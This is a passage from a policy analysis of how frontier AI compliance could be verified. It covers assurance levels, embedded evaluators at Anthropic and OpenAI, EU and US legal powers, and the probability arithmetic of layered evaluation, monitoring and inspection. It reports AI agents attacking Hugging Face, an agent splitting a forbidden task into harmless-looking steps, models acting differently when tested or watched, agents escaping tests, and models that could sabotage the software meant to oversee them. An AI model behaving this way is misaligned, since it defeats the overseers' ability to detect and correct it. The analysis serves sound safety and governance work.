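Verifiers also need enough time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest assessments that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider take more than 20 working days. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. Testers with five days could start many such runs at once, but they could use the results of one run to improve the next only two or three times.

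### How much an outsider should believe

An evaluator with complete access to one model may still know nothing about a stronger model that the developer is hiding. The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose therefore describe how much a company's auditors have to take on trust, rather than how much access they have to a model.

| Assurance level | What auditors take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
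|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and a suggested minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | That the company is not actively deceiving them | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Much less, after years of continuous oversight with white-box access | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Nothing that would let the company deceive them about something important | Not yet feasible |

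The third level suits a regulator that expects some concealment, but neither it nor the "treaty-grade" fourth level is currently achievable. Brundage and colleagues say the obstacles are both technical and organisational. In N's case, a technical obstacle is that auditors would have to account for all the company's chips to rule out a hidden model, and the network taps and sealed computers that might let them do so are still designs.

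Frontier AI has no equivalent of the accounting profession. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about M without web search would expire on the day the company connected M to the web.

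### Why developers and states refuse

The theft of M's weights would be the worst outcome for its developer, because the thief would have M without paying to train it. But evaluators can do a lot of white-box work without holding a copy of the weights. The developer can offer an interface through which evaluators run approved tools on M's internals while the weights stay where they are.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators must learn some of them to do their job. Even the word probabilities in the grey-box example can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally pass on know-how. This worry shaped the negotiations over access in October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*,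 a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

Outsiders could also steal secrets from evaluators, and an evaluator that knows the secrets of several leading developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

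Developers also worry about lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator's report on such an incident could become evidence in court, so a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep evaluators away from the events they most need to study.

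States mainly fear espionage. A foreign inspector who learns how M was trained also learns something about how to train a rival, and one who learns where M's filters fail knows how to get past them. If the state's armed forces use M, the inspector may also learn what they use it for. Iran's complaints about spying and air strikes show how quickly a threatened state comes to see inspectors as part of the threat.

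### Laptops, sealed rooms and cooling-off periods

Developers have many ways to reduce these risks, most of them borrowed from other industries. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gives METR's evaluators company hardware and office space. This lets files stay on machines that Anthropic controls. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list further options, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, escorts, and on-site reading rooms for documents.

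Evaluators can also keep secrets from their own colleagues. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

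The companies and evaluators discussed a ban on working inside two developers at the same time, to stop people from carrying secrets to a competitor. Cooling-off periods go further by making people wait before moving between jobs. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions between auditors and companies, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company may go easy on it, and a former employee may have to judge their own work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols.

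Most of these measures have drawbacks for the verifier. A company-owned laptop can show the company which files interest the evaluators. That hardly matters when both sides want to find the same faults, but a dishonest company would learn which files to clean up first. Another measure, under discussion in October, would have company employees observe the evaluators, which would discourage staff from speaking frankly. Cooling-off periods shrink a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked at the companies they would assess.

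Laptops and sealed rooms don't address a company's fear of lawsuits. Anthropic withholds legally privileged material from METR, as most companies would. But a company could exploit such an exclusion by having its lawyers run every awkward internal investigation. An agreement could prevent this by excluding the lawyers' advice while letting evaluators see the logs and other underlying facts.

### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

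A more pessimistic view is that these measures only soften an unavoidable trade-off, in which each gain in assurance exposes more secrets. The access levels seem to support this view, since each one reveals more than the last. If this is right, distrustful rivals will settle for little assurance.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown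 Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

That is a real trade-off, and the redactions had a reasonable purpose. But the public received only the conclusions of the few METR researchers who saw the confidential information, so its assurance depends on how much it trusts METR. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

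In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that such reliance is a poor basis for safety standards because the science of losing control of AI is too young. There are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. When experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence shows, other experts need to see it. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

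The pessimistic view does not always hold, because verifiers can check some facts about M without learning its secrets. Comparing hashes can confirm that M's weights are the tested ones without revealing them. Sealed computers would allow similar checks on M's answers. If they report a pass or fail for each of 1,000 records, they release at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a one-terabyte model is eight billion times larger. A single bit can still reveal some secrets, such as whether M can break into a hardened network, but in that case the secret is what the verifier is there to find out.

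The trade-off returns when the verifier can't specify the question in advance. A sealed computer can check whether M produced a given answer, but it could not have worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That investigation needed people who were free to follow up whatever they noticed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an AI system reads material too sensitive to share and summarizes it for the auditors. That could help, but the AI assistants in the Hugging Face investigation often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, so auditors would need a way to check the summaries.

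Sealed checking also misses any model that never reaches the sealed computers, such as N in its undeclared building. And the tools are still clumsy. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that secure enclaves, which let evaluators compute on data they cannot read, need all parties to be online at the same time. They think both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

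Sealed and cryptographic methods therefore avoid the trade-off best on narrow questions about declared models, such as whether the running model is the one that was tested. They avoid it least in investigations and searches for undeclared models, where rival states would most want assurance. A regime can reduce the problem by writing as many of its rules as possible in a form that a sealed computer can check, but it should keep the rules that can't be written that way.

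### From confidential pilots to a desk in the office

Outside evaluators used to have far weaker rights. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should regard those pilots as audits. By early 2026, four companies were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its pilot report on rogue deployments.

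In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic appeared to have softened by 8 October. In replies carried by the Indian Express, Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

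Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, in what Anthropic promised would be an ongoing role | Apollo Research: six people for four months. Transluce: about six weeks, with eight more planned for 2027 |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed questions about particular models, training runs or tests |
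| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Apollo may talk to staff OpenAI has approved, and may propose others |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For Apollo, information OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Assessors reach their own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

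Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds its architecture, but Clubic reports that it is generally willing to share it after an internal review if an assessment really needs it.

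These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A veto is odd here, because a mistake about biological weapons could be among the worst a company makes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

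METR's published work from Anthropic does not yet show how well the new terms work. McCandlish says the study of Anthropic's speed began well before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study, a much broader right than redacting only narrow categories. The first embedded report will show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

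The earlier work does show that METR can disagree with its host in public. METR reviewed a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

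### What OpenAI's assessors can examine

OpenAI's four arrangements differ a good deal, and the one with Apollo gives deeper access than most evaluators have ever had. Apollo will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, summarising a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will receive relevant code, data and reasoning records, and can query versions of models saved during training.

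METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It will set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

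As thezvi points out, none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is the biggest omission for verification. Apollo could do excellent work on whether models subvert their training while OpenAI ignored its own rules about when to stop using a model.

The limits on talking to staff are also serious. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the US public radio network NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that embedded evaluation has no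 standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because people misremember things and an evaluator should not publish rumors, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe Apollo's working conditions essential to the pilot.

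That right matters because outsiders can't tell why OpenAI withheld information they cannot see, even though OpenAI has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. A report that lists the refusals at least lets readers notice if they cluster around one subject. Transluce has a tighter restriction, since it will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

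Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the assessment teams and the staff they interview. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported concerns from Nightingale's researchers that the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. An inconclusive finding that lists what Apollo was not shown would still be a useful result for a pilot, if OpenAI and its regulators treat it as a reason for more access and not as a pass.

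OpenAI's scheme falls short of the employee-like access Altman promised, and Anthropic's comes much closer. Neither reaches the third assurance level or is designed to find N. METR's team has a better chance of finding it, because six people with broad access who talk freely to staff might hear about an undeclared model, whereas an assessor restricted to one training run probably would not.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

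METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. METR has less of a conflict of interest than most accounting auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, but losing the free computing would still hurt it. Its donors also include AISI, whose July incident METR is due to review.

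Other evaluators have different interests. Faculty, which is working with Anthropic, is the AI business of Accenture, a large consultancy that sells services to companies. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Nothing suggests that either evaluator has slanted a finding, but a regulator would want to know about such interests before relying on their findings. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure mandatory and standardise the terms of engagement, so that companies couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor.

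SE Gyges, the harshest critic of Anthropic's plan, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

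Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the criticism. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which an evaluator with no real freedom is unlikely to have done. Gyges's point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that Anthropic can send METR's staff away, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

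Public pressure discourages companies from withdrawing outsiders' access, and so do promises to the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and agreed to independent assessments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a company that had discovered something disastrous about its own model might withdraw access anyway, which is when outsiders would most need to stay.

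### What the law can compel in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means.

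The Commission can use Article 92 when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. This is close to an inspection on suspicion, but of a model rather than a place. The articles on general-purpose models give officials no right to enter a building and look for N. They also provide no live view of how customers use M, so the Commission's monitoring depends largely on what the company records and reports.

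Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access, ignoring a demand for information or supplying misleading answers. The maximum fine for breaking the underlying rules is the same, so a company hiding a serious violation might decide it is better off refusing. But under Article 93 the Commission can also call on the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine it for not complying.

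California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also give the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. These reports inform the state about the company's own tests and incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, whose tips may lead to an investigation. But it doesn't empower officials to test a model, monitor it in use or inspect a data centre.

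California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to file a report, making a false statement or breaking the published plan. That is 0.005 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI may be a better way to get information, because a court can order a defendant to hand over documents and make its staff testify. But lawsuits are slow and usually start only after something has gone wrong.

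New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it relies mainly on developers' own declarations, but it also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator that could in time develop the expertise to question them.

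Illinois's SB 315 goes further towards verification by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers. But the audit is routine rather than triggered by suspicion, so if an employee reported N the week after the auditors left, the next scheduled visit would be almost a year away. The US federal order on reviewing models before release is voluntary, so the government could test M early under it only if the developer agreed.

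All these powers are also weakest where states would most need verification. The AI Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so a model that an American company keeps for its own researchers may fall outside it. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If N were part of a secret weapons programme that its developer's government had ordered, the Commission would probably have no right to see it, even if it knew the address.

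## How much the layers detect together

The usual argument is that the layers make up for each other's weaknesses. An evaluation may miss a model's ability to help build a weapon, but a monitor may detect someone using that ability, and inspectors may find what both missed.

The argument for combining layers has three premises: each layer catches some violations, the layers fail for different reasons, and a finding in one layer leads to action in another. If any of these is false, extra layers add cost but little detection.

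### The arithmetic of three layers

Suppose, for illustration, that evaluation misses a certain violation with probability 0.5, monitoring with probability 0.4 and inspection with probability 0.3. If the misses are independent,

*P*(all miss) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Three mediocre checks would then catch 94 per cent of violations. Harack and colleagues give a similar example, in which violators evade one check 20 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time. They calculate that violators would evade both 1 per cent of the time, provided the checks are fully independent.

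Now suppose that in 20 per cent of cases something blinds all three layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Each layer's overall miss rate stays the same, so nobody who tested the layers one at a time would notice a difference. Evaluation still misses 50 per cent of violations, but the common cause now accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points. The other 30 have to come from the remaining 80 per cent of cases. In those cases, the miss rates are

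evaluation: (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.375

monitoring: (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25

inspection: (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.125.

If the misses are independent whenever the common cause is absent,

*P*(all miss) = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.375 × 0.25 × 0.125) ≈ 0.2 + 0.009 ≈ 0.21.

The regime now misses 21 per cent of violations instead of 6 per cent, and almost all of those misses come from the common cause. A fourth layer as good as inspection would reduce the combined miss rate only to about 20 per cent if the same cause could make it fail. A layer that missed half of all violations but was immune to the common cause would reduce it to about 10 per cent. A verifier should therefore often prefer a weaker check whose failures are independent of the other layers' failures to a stronger one that can fail for the same reason they do.

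A verifier that knows only the three layers' separate miss rates can conclude only that the combined miss rate is between zero, if every violation is caught by at least one layer, and 30 per cent, if the other two layers catch nothing that inspection misses.

### Whether each layer catches anything

The evidence is strongest for evaluation. Besides finding ways past models' protective measures, AISI's testers uncovered behaviour in summer 2026 that the developers had not anticipated, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Monitoring has also caught real misbehaviour, such as the OpenAI agent that split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The evidence is weakest for inspections of AI companies, because the investigators who went into OpenAI already knew something had gone wrong.

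These successes show that the layers catch some violations, but the share they catch is unknown because nobody knows how many violations all the layers missed.

Some checks catch almost nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process and relies heavily on what states report about themselves. Wasil and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union, while a party to the convention, secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. A monitoring layer that consists of a company's own summaries would have the same weakness if the company were determined to lie.

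Each layer's miss rate also depends on the violation, which a single figure hides. The numbers below are again illustrative, and those for inspection include the chance that inspectors never visit.

| Violation | Evaluation misses | Monitoring misses | Inspection misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M is more dangerous than the company declared | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| The company weakens M's filters after release | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
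| The company runs N, a stronger model, in a declared data centre | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The company runs N in an undeclared building | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Only the first violation in the table faces all three layers. The last faces only one weak layer, so a company that can afford a secret data centre would choose that violation. Multiplying the layers' miss rates makes sense within a row, but a calculating violator will choose the row where detection is least likely.

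### What could blind several layers at once

The most obvious weakness the three layers share is their dependence on the inspected company. It gives the evaluators their copy of M, keeps the logs that monitors search and stores the checkpoints that inspectors would open. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators most of their transcripts only after the investigators pointed out the limitations of its first selection. A company with something to hide could have made the same selection and refused to add to it. Governments also depend on companies for information. According to Inc. Russia, much of the data in AISI's November letter to the prime minister came from developers' internal estimates.

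M could also weaken several layers by itself if it stopped writing out its reasoning, because evaluators, monitors and investigators all read it. Taylor and colleagues observe that this reasoning helps to reveal when a model is gaming an evaluation. Without it, evaluators would lose an important warning that a test had gone wrong, the monitor would lose its best clue, and investigators would have a poorer record. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of that research, warns that such pressures could compound, and that some of the loss could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight relies on.

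Experiments support part of this concern. Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and OpenAI's agents wrote less reasoning when told they were being monitored. But no one has measured how often a model that fools its evaluators also escapes its monitors on the same violation, so we don't know whether the common cause operates 2 per cent of the time or 40 per cent.

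Evaluators may share blind spots if they use the same methods or the same contractor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped a test or acted without authorisation. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that the Israeli firm Irregular was evaluating the agents in multiple cases. This shows that rival companies can depend on the same tester, but it does not establish that Irregular was at fault, and failing to contain a model is different from failing to notice its abilities. It is plausible that evaluators with similar methods miss the same abilities, but there is less evidence for this.

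*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes agents that produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter says that the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI expects that companies will have to hand more of the checking to other AI systems, and that errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

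Google DeepMind has argued that its models are unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. An outside critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), warns of a circular dependence. If AI systems help write the monitors, evaluators and logging software that later oversee AI, a misbehaving model could attack the oversight itself. Even without sabotage, AI reviewers have adopted the viewpoint of agents they were checking, and they missed more violations when they could read those agents' reasoning.

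*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives reasons for optimism: AI systems leave extensive records of their work, and companies can watch them continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with human staff. AI reviewers might well catch many more ordinary mistakes than people would, but all miss the same few serious ones. A verifier could reduce that risk by using AI reviewers from different developers and having people read a random sample of the cases they cleared.

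Governments can remove a layer too. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon, but its access still rests on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods partly by how much cooperation they need from the suspected state. Evaluation, monitoring and inspection are much alike on that measure, because a state can stop all three by refusing all access, though it can't stop satellites or spies that way.

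When a party refuses to cooperate, the verifier at least knows that it cannot check compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that the party has broken the rules, or making refusal itself a violation. Neither rule helps when M's reasoning gradually becomes uninformative and the verifier still finds no problems at any layer.

Dependence between layers can also work against the violator. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such construction, so the state may have to hire one whose employees might talk. Evading one layer then increases the chance that another will catch the violation, and multiplying the miss rates would understate the regime's chance of detecting it.

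### Whether a finding leads to action

AISI tests models before and after release, and developers use its results to strengthen their protective measures, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But AISI cannot approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye notes, so a company that disagrees with a finding can release the model without acting on it.

The link from monitoring to inspection is weaker. Outsiders investigated the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI invited them. Nuclear inspectors have more formal powers, yet the IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria.

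The timing of the response also matters. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that detection after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans. If a regime detects 94 per cent of violations but someone acts in time on only half of those detected, it stops 47 per cent of violations.

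### Layers in parallel and layers in a chain

The 6 per cent figure assumes that the layers run in parallel, so that inspectors visit whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. Many proposals instead send inspectors only after an alarm. Suppose that they need one from either evaluation or monitoring, and that a finding counts only if they confirm it. With the same miss rates, at least one alarm sounds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, and inspectors confirm 70 per cent of the violations they are sent to find:

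*P*(detection) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

In a stricter chain, the verifier would monitor M closely only if the evaluation raised an alarm, and inspect only if monitoring raised another. This chain would detect 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of violations. The same three layers can detect 94, 56 or 21 per cent, depending on how the verifier connects them.

Inspections are expensive and intrusive, so it makes sense to chain the layers and inspect only when an earlier one finds a problem. But if the first layer misses a violation, no inspection takes place. This is roughly what happened in Iraq before 1991, when the accounts for declared material balanced and the IAEA rarely looked further.

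Random inspections partly repair the problem. Take a violation that evaluation and monitoring cannot see at all. A purely triggered regime will never find it. If inspectors also visit a random 10 per cent of sites each quarter, and recognise the violation 70 per cent of the time when they reach the right site, they have a 7 per cent chance of finding it each quarter. Over two years that becomes

1 − 0.93^8 ≈ 44%.

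Visiting 25 per cent of sites each quarter would raise it to about 79 per cent. Both figures assume that the violation continues and that a second visit has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed.

Random visits also show how far to trust the other layers. If inspectors visit 60 sites that the monitor has not flagged and find nothing, the share of unflagged sites with violations is probably below 7 per cent, allowing for the 30 per cent of violations that inspectors overlook. If they find several violations, the monitor should be reviewed.

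Inspectors who picked sites at random from a list of data centres would never visit N's undeclared building, because it wouldn't be on the list. It might be on a longer list of large electricity customers, but most of those would be factories and hospitals, so each visit would be less likely to find anything.

### False alarms and false confidence

More layers also mean more chances to accuse an honest company. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest companies, independently of the others, and misses violations at the same illustrative rates as before. The overall rates of false accusations and missed violations then depend on how many alarms the verifier requires before it acts.

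| Alarms required | Violations missed | Honest companies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 14.3% |
| Two | 35% | 0.7% |
| Three | 79% | 0.01% |

A verifier that acts on one alarm will act against about 143 of every 1,000 honest companies, while one that waits for three will act against almost no honest companies but will also miss most violators. A regime can avoid a single threshold by matching its response to the evidence, as with the escalating steps that Baker and colleagues propose. For example, one alarm might lead to a written question, and two to an inspection.

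False confidence is harder to see because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies hide a violation, and that all three layers are silent about one company. Leaving false alarms aside, a verifier who assumes independence will calculate

*P*(violation | silence) = (0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9) ≈ 0.7%.

With the common cause from the earlier example, the correct figure is 2.3 per cent, more than three times as high. A government could reasonably accept the lower risk but not this one.

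A layer can also be formally in place and detect almost nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved targets suggested by an AI system in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how it had chosen them. Adding such an approval step to a verification regime would hardly improve detection. The critique of DeepMind's argument similarly objects that DeepMind assumed, without demonstrating it, that its AI systems would face oversight at least as strong as its human employees do. The reviewers also expected people to examine AI systems less carefully as they came to trust them.

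### What published designs count as a layer

Authors count different things when they describe verification, so a design with six layers is not necessarily safer than one with three. Baker and colleagues propose six layers, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose three. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an international agency that would introduce its checks in five phases.

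| Design | What counts as a layer | How the parts are connected | What could weaken several at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A set of similar methods that covers both declared and undeclared compute | In parallel | A few loyal people who can keep a secret |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | A stage of monitoring or response | Anomalies trigger inspections | Gaps in the monitoring data |
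| Krawec | A stream of information | Analysts compare the streams | A false company statement that enters several streams |
| Belfield | A phase in building an agency | Inspections protect the monitoring | Undetected tampering before inspections begin |

Baker and colleagues use the strictest definition of a layer, which must be able to check compliance on its own, from the accuracy of declarations to the absence of secret data centres. By that standard, pre-deployment evaluation, runtime monitoring and challenge inspections might together make up one layer, because each covers only part of the problem.

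Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call these "largely independent". That seems too generous for the last three, which all work better when many people know about a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, but Baker and colleagues accept that automation could shrink such teams. Harack and colleagues doubt that whistleblowing would work against secret government projects, because a state can choose loyal staff or threaten their families. The taps and sensors also share a weakness, because both would probably need computers that the two sides trust to analyse the data. Against a determined state, the six layers may therefore provide closer to three independent chances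 of detection.

Baker and colleagues treat inspections for hidden data centres as a supplement, because inspections could miss a data centre that is well hidden or widely dispersed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give inspections a larger role. Their three layers are a worldwide monitoring network, on-site inspection, and the right to a challenge inspection, with automatic triggers. Most of these inspections depend on the network detecting something, so the layers are closer to a chain than to three parallel checks. Government requests and routine visits to the most important facilities allow some inspections even when the network detects nothing.

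The design draws on 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of arrangements. In treaties with more members, international bodies did the inspecting in 47 per cent. Using the same database, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues find in *Who Watches?* that such bodies handled 9 of 13 challenge arrangements, but only 21 per cent of arrangements overall. This supports giving challenge inspections to an international body, but it reflects what negotiators agreed to, and there is little evidence here of what inspectors caught.

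Krawec's streams are open sources, voluntary disclosures, and outsiders' own measurements or inspections. Of the three tools Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a public database of news, research papers and company announcements, followed by fuller voluntary reporting. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware are the least feasible because they would need a central authority with the power to demand them. This order is probably right, but it means the easiest tools to introduce depend most on what companies choose to reveal. If M's developer publishes a false figure and the database collects newspaper articles that repeat it, an analyst may count one source several times.

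Belfield would start with evaluations and cooperation between national institutes, then agree common standards, begin remote monitoring and finally try out inspections. The inspectors would have a narrow task, perhaps examining randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Harack and colleagues call this compound verification, in which one method covers a known weakness in another. It directly addresses a common cause of failure, and it exposes fewer trade secrets than a general search. Its drawback is that nobody would check whether the monitoring data were genuine until the new agency reached the inspection phase, which could be a long wait. Belfield notes that the IAEA took about thirteen years to agree its model text on inspections.

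### M's passage through a complete regime

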